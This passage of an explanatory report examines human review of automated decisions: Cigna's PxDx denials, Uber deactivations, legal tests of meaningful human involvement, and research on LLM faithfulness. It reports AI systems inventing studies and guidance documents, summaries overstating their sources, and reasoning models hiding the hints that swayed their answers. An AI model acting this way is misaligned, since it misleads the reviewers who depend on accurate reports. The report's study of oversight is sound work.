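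That makes 360,000 seconds, or about 100 hours, for all the doctors together. At one minute per claim, the job would have taken 5,000 hours, or about 15 doctors working full-time for the two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

The savings depended on that speed. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, reviewed by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. It estimated that this would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If the executives' figure is right, having a nurse and a doctor review each of those claims would have cost more than denying them saved.

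Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test. His doctor had suspected a deficiency because of his bone pain, and the test confirmed it. A medical director who rechecked the match between the codes and the list might have found no error, because the reason for the test was in van Terheyden's medical history. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the blood draw, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified. The second doctor's mistake suggests that opening the record is necessary for this kind of decision but doesn't guarantee a good one.

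### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) responded in a press release that PxDx, which it uses for about 50 cheap tests and procedures, is software, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm". In a fact sheet, Cigna calls it "simple sorting technology" and says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. The check happens after treatment, so it affects payment, not access to care, and a physician can appeal or resubmit the claim with a different code. According to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, in the trade publication Becker's, Cigna also said that mismatches go to a physician for individual review in groups of no more than 50.

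Looking up two codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a fixed procedure for reaching an answer, though it is much simpler than what an LLM does. The simplicity helps Cigna in one respect. A lookup gives the same answer every time and anyone can inspect the list, so a doctor has little reason to repeat it. A doctor could, however, add knowledge of the patient that the codes leave out. The 94% figure describes how the software treats claims, not how the doctors treat the remaining 6%. The limit of 50 is not much reassurance either, because 50 claims at 1.2 seconds each take one minute.

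In court, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says medical directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. It does not list the patient's medical record. So even if Cigna proves that its doctors took much longer than 1.2 seconds, they may have reviewed little more than the information the software had already compared.

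### "Pushes the button"

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to go ahead. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) deals with two separate requirements for a human decision.

The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Judge Drozd wrote that Cigna read this as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", and he found that this reading conflicted with the plan's plain language. A California statute also allows only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Drozd wrote that, on the patients' account, the doctors could not even oversee the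 algorithm with 1.2 seconds per request.

At that stage a judge must assume the patients' factual claims are true, so the order doesn't establish that they are. Drozd also dismissed the claim for the unpaid benefits. Cigna says this was because the patients could not point to anything in their plans that required it to pay. The two results are compatible because an insurer can break its promise about how it reviews a claim even when the plan allows it to deny that claim.

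Three of the six patients, including the one the case is named after, lost their claims about PxDx because they had nothing to rebut Cigna's evidence that PxDx wasn't used in their cases. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a particular letter, and that no such letters existed for these three.

The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient from the case on 12 August, leaving two. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed twelve days later, the parties report that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. They propose a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask to represent a wider class. The existing schedule puts the trial on 30 November 2027, so neither side has yet had to prove at trial how long the doctors spent or what they saw. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

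California has meanwhile made its statute more specific. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids an AI, "algorithm, or other software tool" from denying care on grounds of medical necessity. The physician who decides must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. For decisions the bill covers, it no longer matters much whether PxDx is an algorithm or a sorting tool. A doctor who had only the codes and the coverage policy would not meet the requirement, regardless of how long the review took.

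### Uber: reviewers who could not be shown to have reviewed

The drivers in the Dutch case lost their livelihood when Uber deactivated their accounts. Uber had used automated fraud signals to identify them as suspects, and told them they had broken its terms by committing fraud. The drivers then asked Uber for information about the personal data behind its decisions, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have a stronger right to an explanation when a decision is solely automated. The court therefore had to decide whether Uber's staff had meaningfully taken part in the decisions.

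Uber told the BBC that it deactivated drivers' accounts only after manual review, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. The lower court accepted that humans had been involved, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. The appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to a note that Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers' side, wrote for his chambers, Fountain Court.

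The appeal court gave weight to the fact that Uber's reviewers had no personal contact with the drivers, and that Uber had explained little about the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge. The lack of contact is weak evidence by itself, because a trained investigator could carefully review a driver's trips, payments and locations without calling anyone. But a driver may know something missing from Uber's data, such as that a faulty phone reported the wrong location, and reviewers have good reason to ask when an accusation of fraud would end someone's income.

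Uber's silence about its reviewers is more damaging. Only Uber could say who they were, what they opened and how they weighed it, so its failure to do so counted against it. The government had the same problem in the humanities case.

The ruling gave the drivers information but did not give them their jobs back. The court granted most of the requests in this case and two related ones, according to the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day.

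A newer Dutch collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, challenges how Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The claimants allege that no person takes part in those decisions, so the quality of a review may matter less in that case.

### What the legal tests require

The main tests of human involvement differ in what they require. For each test, the table shows whether the person must be able to understand the output, whether they must have the power to change the result, and what else they must look at.

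| Test | Understanding | Power to change the result | Information beyond the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, as EU regulators' guidelines interpret it | Competence | Yes | All the relevant data |
| SCHUFA judgment | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; what matters is how strongly the decision draws on the score |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified; involvement must be "meaningful" |
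| Guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator | Must interpret the output | Yes | All available input data, and additional factors |
| California privacy rules on automated decisions | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Yes | Any other information relevant to the decision |
| California health insurance law | Must be competent in the clinical issues | The professional must make the decision | Provider's recommendation, clinical history, individual circumstances |
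| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to interpret the output | Yes | None specified |

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions include explicit consent. The article doesn't apply if a company can show human involvement, so companies have an incentive to add a person whose only job is to approve the decisions. The regulators' guidelines therefore don't count token gestures as human involvement. The article itself contains none of the detail in the table.

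SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for banks and argued that the banks made the decisions. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every loan applicant with a poor score. A bank employee's final signature would not necessarily change the result. The court didn't say what percentage of decisions must follow the score for the ruling to apply, or what happens when an employee investigates each case properly and still nearly always agrees with the score.

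The British Act replaced Article 22 in UK law, and its new rules have applied since February 2026. It permits most automated decisions as long as people can object and obtain human intervention, but it sets tighter limits when a company uses sensitive data. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how much the decision relied on profiling. The more detailed requirements in the table come from the ICO's guidance on AI, which predates the Act. Such guidance is easier for a reviewer to follow than the statute but has less legal force.

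California's privacy agency has written the clearest version. Its regulations count a person as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision based on that analysis. Businesses already using automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A Cigna doctor who had full authority to refuse a denial but saw only the codes and the policy would meet the third condition but fail the second. This is only an illustration, because a separate California law covers health insurers' decisions on medical necessity.

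Article 14 of the EU AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, interpret or override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. But a system could meet these requirements by giving the overseer a clear explanation and a working override button, even if nobody compared its output with the original documents. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has delayed them until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that are already regulated.

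Of these tests, only the California statutes and regulations and, in Europe, the regulators' guidance require a reviewer to look beyond the AI's output. A court could derive the same requirement from SCHUFA or the British Act, but neither states it explicitly.

The quality unit's duties in releasing a drug batch come from the GMP rules, not from any of these tests. Most of the tests protect individuals from decisions about themselves, and Article 14 covers only listed uses of AI, which do not include reading batch records. The privacy laws could still matter if a plant used an AI's findings against its staff. For example, if a company dismissed an operator because the AI attributed a deviation to operator error, the case would be much like Uber's. The California definition is still a useful model for batch review, because it states what a plant could ask of its own reviewers.

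### Time per case as evidence

Software can easily log how long a review takes, and the patients' case against Cigna relies heavily on these times. A very short time can prove that a reviewer did not read the record. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed, a person reads about five words in 1.2 seconds, the review time ProPublica reported. Nobody could open and read a medical record that quickly, so if that figure is right, Cigna's doctors cannot have been doing so routinely.

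The average is weaker evidence about any single claim. If the doctors had spent a full minute on each of 3,000 claims and about 0.6 seconds on each of the other 297,000, the average would still be 1.2 seconds. The spread of times and how the software measured them would be more informative, but the published figures include neither.

Some good checks are quick. Suppose a plant's software shows the reviewer an image of the two handwritten times for the syrup beside the current 24-hour limit. The reviewer might notice within ten seconds that the AI had misread 14:10 as 17:10, but would need longer to judge whether a pump repair caused the delay. A minimum review time makes sense only after the company has decided what the reviewer must examine for each kind of finding.

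A long recorded time is poor evidence that a review took place. The log may show only how long a case was open on a screen, perhaps while the reviewer was on the telephone. Even an attentive reviewer achieves little if the relevant document is missing. For example, a doctor could study two codes for an hour and still learn nothing about the condition of van Terheyden's bones.

Managers can distort the figures too. A later ProPublica story describes Cigna dashboards from early 2022 that listed a "handle time" of four minutes for a prior authorisation, in which the insurer approves treatment in advance. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her that they could not do the job well in four minutes. Once staff know the target, their times partly reflect it rather than the difficulty of the cases. A minimum time would create the opposite problem, since a reviewer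 could finish early and wait. A log of the documents each reviewer opened would be more relevant to the California rules, though people can open documents without reading them.

### Override rate as evidence

The override rate is the share of AI findings that reviewers change or reject. When there is good reason to think the AI makes errors, a low rate can reveal that reviewers are approving findings without assessing them. The ICO's guidance warns that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. Evidence of assessment is important because careful reviewers of a very accurate system will also agree with it nearly all the time.

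The rate mixes together three things that a company would want to know separately. Let *e* be the share of the AI's findings that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong findings that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of correct findings that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Very different situations can produce the same result, as these invented figures show.

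| Wrong AI findings (*e*) | Wrong findings rejected (*c*) | Correct findings rejected (*f*) | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 0% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 1% |
| 0% | No wrong findings to reject | 1% | 1% |

In the first row, the reviewer catches half the errors, and one finding in a hundred gets through wrong. In the second, nine in a hundred do. In the third, the reviewer only makes things worse. A manager who sees "1%" on a dashboard cannot tell which of these plants is theirs. A fall in the rate could mean either that the AI has improved or that the reviewers have stopped paying attention.

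A company could make its override rate look healthier by setting the AI to raise more doubtful flags, which reviewers would reject with little effort. Reviewers would still catch no more errors among the serious findings.

The override rate leaves out cases that never reach a reviewer. At Cigna, the software pays most PxDx claims automatically, and doctors see only the mismatches. A wrongly paid claim costs somebody money, but in a plant where reviewers see only what the software flags, a missed breach could reach patients before any reviewer has had a chance to override the software.

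Appeals provide an outside check on some decisions, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a House committee, told Cigna in a letter that about 80% of certain appealed denials of prior authorisation were reversed. She suggested that PxDx might be wrongly leaving patients with bills if its figures were similar. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% appealed and 80% of them won, 4% of all denials would be reversed. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from about 4% to 99%, because nobody would have reviewed the other 95%.

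Nobody appeals on behalf of a drug batch, and patients complain only after they have been harmed. To separate *e*, *c* and *f*, a drug plant needs cases where it already knows the right answer. It can create them by inserting known errors into the records its reviewers check.

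## How far summaries, citations and stated reasoning match the source

FDA told Purolea that a person must clear every AI output, and FDA's own staff now have a similar task. In June 2025 FDA launched Elsa, an LLM-based assistant that helps employees read, write and summarise. The agency said staff were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical trial plans and to identify high-priority inspection targets. Elsa could also summarise reports of side effects and compare drug labels. An employee who gets a summary in place of the full document has to decide whether to rely on it.

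In the first reports from FDA staff, some employees considered Elsa accurate while others said it could give wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). Later that month Jeremy Walsh, FDA's chief AI officer, told a conference that Elsa "can't hallucinate" (invent facts or sources) when it works on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. RAPS reported that Walsh then narrowed his claim, saying Elsa could not hallucinate if staff used it on a library of documents with forced citations, but could without a library, like any other LLM.

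In July CNN published accounts from six current and former FDA employees. Gizmodo counted three who found Elsa helpful for work such as meeting notes and summaries, and three who said it made up studies. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025) quotes one employee as telling CNN, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." HHS replied that CNN had taken FDA's information out of context and led its story with "disgruntled former employees" and people who had never used the current version of Elsa. Walsh acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system that staff say frequently invents*.

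In NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, an FDA reviewer said that Elsa's apparent quotation from an agency guidance document was so believable that colleagues searched FDA's network for the document. The reviewer no longer used Elsa for letters that cite guidance, because it invented guidance documents. HHS told NOTUS that LLMs "inherently hallucinate" and that FDA had therefore added guardrails, disclaimers and training.

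A few anonymous accounts are not enough to estimate the error rate of a tool that, by Walsh's estimate, about 6,000 people used each week. They don't refute his narrower claim either. The same reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had no access to agency files, so the invented guidance may well have come from the ordinary mode. But the narrower claim is less reassuring than it seems, because an LLM that is forced to cite a document can still cite one that doesn't support its sentence.

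FDA now uses Elsa much more widely. *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025) reports that more than 70% of staff were using it by December 2025. In May 2026 FDA released Elsa 4.0, which can turn scanned documents into searchable text, and began connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that FDA had also replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini, so the 2025 complaints are about a different system. Athni warns that an error can now spread further through a review, and that sudden staff cuts could leave too few people to catch it.

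FDA says its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and "output implementation", but its release gives no error rate. Officials at a conference in May described an automated framework, REN Bench, that tests LLM outputs against FDA's own datasets, according to Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. One official, Steven Musser, warned that an AI might report that 100 papers found a substance dangerous and three did not, without assessing the quality of any of the studies. In November the agency said staff may use AI in an "assistive capacity" for reviews, inspections and investigations, according to National Law Review's *FDA Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). Researchers have published better measurements of other LLMs, mostly older ones.

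### Summaries that claim more than the source

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten LLMs with the original texts (200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals) to find conclusions that had become broader. A summary could broaden a conclusion by dropping a quantity, so that a result about some patients became one about patients in general, by changing the past tense to the present, or by turning a description into a recommendation.

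Even harmless-looking changes like these can matter in a drug plant. Suppose a record shows that samples from one batch of syrup met the microbial limit after 30 hours. A summary that reads "the syrup meets the microbial limit after 30 hours" turns a result for one batch into a property of the product. A reviewer could mistake that one result for the study required for a "minor" grade.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the test, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number of summaries with such a conclusion rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. This instruction also made broad conclusions more likely across the models, so a company can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a prompt will help.

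Meta's LLaMA 3.3 did worst, with odds of a broad conclusion about 39 times those of the original abstracts. Odds make the difference sound larger than it is. For the medical abstracts, the share with broad conclusions rose from 20 in 100 to about 90 in 100. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

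People who summarise science also exaggerate, so the researchers compared LLM summaries of the full articles with summaries experts wrote for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the LLM summaries as in the experts'. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

The study measured only how broad the conclusions were, and a broader conclusion may still be correct. Its coding also gave a change of tense the same weight as the loss of an important limit. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and vendors have replaced them. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones in this test, though ChatGPT-4.5 did considerably better than ChatGPT-4o. Neither the vendor nor the release date reliably predicts how well a model will do, so a company has to test the version it uses.

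*Faithful by Design* (2026), a small study, found similar problems in LLM-written summaries of clinical trials. One annotator scored 51 items from the summaries on a scale from 1 (a clear violation of faithfulness to the source) to 3 (full faithfulness). Scores were lowest for unsupported claims, averaging 1.55. If the annotator gave only whole-number scores, at least 45% of the items must have received a 1 on this measure. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, and numerical results were often imprecise or wrong. These scores describe the models before the researchers tried to improve them. Because there was only one annotator, it is unknown how closely another reader would have agreed.

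Neither study used batch records or deviation reports. Financial texts are somewhat closer to these, since they also combine numbers, dates and cautious wording. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), a paper on detecting LLM errors, lists ten kinds of error in summaries of such texts. Six transfer easily to the syrup plant, as these invented examples show.

| Error | Batch record | Summary |
|---|---|---|
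| Dropped qualifier | The repair may have caused the delay | The repair caused the delay |
| Invented cause | A repair and a delay, noted separately | The repair caused the delay |
| Lost negation | Sample not taken at 24 hours | Sample taken at 24 hours |
| Wrong order of events | Seal replaced after filling began | Filling waited for the new seal |
| Merged claims | Batch 11 stood too long; batch 12 passed its microbial test | The batch stood too long but passed its microbial test |
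| Over-generalisation | Three samples from the top of the tank passed | The syrup passed |

All six summaries read well. A reviewer would find each error by opening the right page of the source. The merged claims would probably take the longest to find, because each half is true of some batch.

The paper defines an error as a claim in the summary that the source contradicts or does not support, so a missing fact usually does not count as one. Commercial tools can have the same gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines an LLM that a company used to grade AI-written clinical notes against transcripts. The LLM was instructed not to count information in the transcript but missing from the note as an error, and not to flag it. The researchers compared this prompt with one that left out the exclusion and another that asked for clinically significant omissions.

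The original instructions were worded that way because a summary has to leave most things out, but under them a note could omit a patient's allergy and still get a perfect grade. A drug company that buys a tool with a high "faithfulness" score should ask whether the test counted omissions, and who decided which ones mattered. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes looking for omissions by starting from the source text instead of the summary. In the Purolea example, a person would likewise start from the list of requirements.

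A summary can therefore help a reviewer decide which record to open first, but it is poor support for closing a record the reviewer has not opened.

### Citations that exist but don't support the claim

A search of the agency's files was enough to show that the guidance FDA staff were looking for did not exist. Software can do that search automatically, but it is harder to detect a citation that misstates what a real document says.

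Human-edited scholarship also contains citations that misstate their sources. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the reasoning that LLMs write out reflects how they reach their answers. They report in their abstract that larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) cites the study as finding that larger models were generally more faithful, which is nearly the opposite. The cited paper is real and on topic, and the claim is plausible, so only a reader who opens the earlier paper will notice the conflict.

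Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLMs' medical answers are not supported by the sources they cite. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits an answer into single statements and uses another LLM to check each one against its cited source. They ran it on seven models, with 800 questions and about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

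An unsupported statement can still be true, and the grading LLM agreed with the consensus of three doctors only 88% of the time. The models are also old, but the share of statements that are supported will still differ from the share of answers that are fully supported. If a summary makes ten statements and each independently has a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all ten are is only about 60%. A vendor that reports 95% accuracy per statement and a reviewer who finds an unsupported statement in four summaries out of ten could both be right.

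Legal research tools are a closer comparison with Elsa's document libraries. They use retrieval, in which the software searches a collection of documents and gives the LLM the passages it finds. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a legal database.

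Retrieval clearly helped, but it did not eliminate hallucination. The tests date from 2024 and included difficult questions, some with false premises, so the percentages do not describe everyday use today. A plant's collection of procedures is far smaller than a legal database, which should make the right document easier to find, but it may contain eight versions of the same procedure that differ in one number. If the AI cites an outdated version, the finding may be wrong even though the citation is genuine and the quotation exact.

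A citation is a better pointer than a summary because it identifies which page to open, and the evidence is what the reviewer finds on that page.

### Stated reasoning and the actual cause of an answer

An LLM can also write out steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In the syrup case, it might list the two times, subtract them, compare the result with the limit and report a breach. A reviewer can ask whether those steps are correct, while researchers who study faithfulness ask whether the steps led the model to its answer.

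Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by inserting mistakes into the reasoning, or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the final answer changed. If someone altered "26 h 30 min" to "23 h 30 min" in the syrup reasoning and the model still reported a breach, its answer could not have depended much on the subtraction. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

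In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs that a model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

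The equivalent in a drug plant would be a comment in the deviation form such as "Production considers this minor". If the AI grades the deviation as minor, it may justify the grade with the mixing temperature and the length of the delay without mentioning the comment. A reviewer might agree with every sentence of that justification, and the company could detect the comment's influence only by running the same record again without it.

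Both models in that test were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models described the cues that influenced them much more reliably than any ordinary model they tested, including GPT-4o. They caution that their tasks were artificial and covered only one aspect of faithfulness. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found reasoning models more faithful, though not entirely so. It describes a way to check faithfulness without planting a cue, by asking two questions that can't both be answered yes. If an AI answers yes to both "Did the syrup stand for more than 24 hours?" and "Did it stand for 24 hours or less?", and gives plausible reasons each time, at least one set of reasons is a rationalisation.

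These results arguably make written reasoning look worse than it is. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so it can easily leave the hint out. It is less free to leave out steps when a problem is too hard to solve without writing them down. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that a chain of thought may be highly informative for this reason, even when it fails such tests. But many compliance findings are simple. Subtracting two times or choosing "minor" from three grades needs few written steps, so the stated steps may have had little to do with the result.

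*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works internally. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because it omits key factors from its reasoning.

A reviewer approving a single finding can check each step of the AI's stated reasoning against the documents, so it matters less whether that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the AI actually reached the finding. Faithfulness becomes important when a company wants to infer from good explanations in 50 cases that the AI will handle the next 5,000 properly. If the AI reported breaches only because the form had the word "deviation" at the top, it would miss breaches on forms without that word.

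### Why SHAP does not explain a sentence

Companies sometimes hope to avoid this problem with feature attribution, a family of methods that calculate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The best known are SHAP and LIME, which appear as examples in the draft EU rules on AI in drug manufacturing. LIME varies one case's inputs slightly and fits a simpler model to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

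It works well on a classifier, a model that sorts cases into fixed categories. Suppose a classifier gives each deviation a score for being "major" and uses two facts, with these invented results:

| Facts the classifier receives | Score for "major" |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Hold time exceeded | 40% |
| Microbial test missing | 20% |
| Both | 70% |

If the hold time is added first, it raises the score by 30 points, from 10% to 40%. If it is added after the missing test, it raises the score by 50 points, from 20% to 70%. Its Shapley value is the average, 40 points. The missing test adds 10 or 30 points depending on the order, so its value is 20 points. The starting score of 10% plus these two values equals the final 70%. An expert can see what drove the score and object if, say, the operator's name contributed 30 points.

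An LLM writes a sentence as a series of tokens, each a word or part of one, and every token depends on the record, the prompt and the tokens already written. SHAP explains one score at a time, so it would need a separate calculation for each token. In "no effect on quality expected", the word "expected" depends largely on the words just before it, so explaining that token would give a reviewer no information about the syrup.

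Leaving a fact out of a classifier's input is fairly easy to interpret, but deleting the word "not" from "sample not taken" creates a record with the opposite meaning. Longer inputs also have far more combinations of parts to keep or remove. Twenty inputs have about a million combinations, while a 1,000-word record has more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so software can try only a tiny fraction of them.

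Even a perfect calculation of what influenced a finding would not show the reviewer whether the finding matches the source. It could show that the entry for the end of mixing had a strong influence, but not that the AI had misread 14:10 as 17:10. It also could not explain an omission, because the summary contains no words about the missing item to trace back to the source.

In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) warns that explanation can turn into narration if companies ask an LLM to account for itself. "A model asked to explain its reasoning produces more model output," he writes. His article is a practitioner's argument, not an experiment, but the tests with planted hints support it. Attribution is still of some use for diagnosis. Researchers have applied Shapley values to the tokens in an LLM's reasoning, and a high value for "Production considers this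 minor" would be a good reason to investigate.

### Exact quotations linked to the page

For each finding, the most useful explanation for a reviewer may simply be the exact words the AI relied on, with a link to the page they came from. Ordinary software, without an LLM, could then check that those words appear there, character for character. If the document was digital text, this check would stop invented guidance and altered numbers before a person saw them.

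Linked quotations would also make checking faster. At ten seconds for each comparison instead of a minute, the 1,000 comparisons in the earlier example would take less than three hours instead of nearly 17. The ten seconds are a guess, and experiments would have to test whether reviewers catch more errors when they see linked quotations.

The automatic check of quotations is less reliable for handwritten records. If the software that converts a scanned page into text misreads 14:10 as 17:10, the AI will quote "17:10", and the quotation will match the converted text. The link therefore has to open an image of the original page, and a person has to check the digits. For an electronic record, the reviewer may also need the audit trail, because a quotation can match an entry that was falsified.

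Even an exact quotation can mislead if the AI leaves out other evidence. For example, the AI might quote an operator's note that blames a deviation on a pump repair but omit the maintenance log, which rules the repair out as the cause. To catch this, someone has to search the record for evidence against the stated cause. A "no deviation" result needs quotations as much as a flag does, because otherwise the reviewer has no passage to check.

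A quotation that the reviewer has checked in context on the original page is evidence of what the record contains. The reviewer can compare it with the current procedure to determine whether the syrup stood too long, but may need other evidence to determine why it did or whether the delay was harmless, because the batch record may not include that information. If the AI grades the delay "minor" and has no stability study to quote, the grade is only a suggestion, and the reviewer has to find the study or ask for one.

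## Experiments on people who check AI output

A link to the original page helps only if the reviewer opens it and notices the error. To test this, several research teams have planted wrong answers in AI output and counted how many went uncaught. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people a task similar to comparing an AI's finding with a batch record.

### Checking emissions figures

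The participants were US residents who do paid tasks online. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 1 covers a company's own operations, Scope 2 the electricity it buys and Scope 3 the rest of its value chain, such as business travel. Participants marked the figure correct or incorrect, using rules at the bottom of the screen for choosing the right figure.

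No AI took part. The researchers wrote the statements themselves and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that LLMs had made with similar tables. Everyone saw the same ten tables, but the conditions differed in three ways, which made eight groups:

| What differed | One half of the participants | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a figure | Had to enter the correct one | Only had to mark it incorrect |
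| The AI's first three figures | All correct | All wrong |
| Pay | £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% | No bonus |

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, in which four of the AI's figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%, and the participants scored only about ten percentage points higher.

Participants' success depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of errors such as the AI confusing two digits, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a real number from the wrong year or scope. They caught 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the rules to notice. One table contained a correct figure that only a person familiar with two ways of accounting for purchased electricity could confirm, and 21% of participants judged it correctly.

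The misread 14:10 in the syrup record is the easy kind of error if the reviewer sees the original page, but participants missed nearly one in five such errors even with the right number in front of them. Counting the hold time from the wrong step is more like the hard kind. Quality staff should catch many more of these errors than the participants did, because they know their own procedures, but the result is still a reason to have the reviewers who know the process best check root causes and severity grades.

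Participants spent an average of 55 seconds on each table, whether or not they judged it correctly. In a statistical model that controlled for other differences between people, slower reviewers caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Review time was therefore a poor guide to whether a particular answer was right, which also makes it harder to use review times like Cigna's as evidence.

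### When only objectors have to do extra work

People who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures by mistake. The paper's abstract emphasises the missed errors, but overall accuracy was slightly higher with the requirement, at 68% against 66%, and the statistical model showed no difference in accuracy. One possible reason is that people who have to look for the right figure sometimes find that the AI already had it.

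Accuracy gives equal weight to wrong rejections and wrong acceptances, but in a drug plant wrong acceptances are worse. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a finding of "no deviation" causes an unnecessary second look, while one who wrongly accepts it may release a bad batch. If a requirement led reviewers to make five more wrong acceptances and five fewer wrong rejections, accuracy would stay the same even though patients would be worse off.

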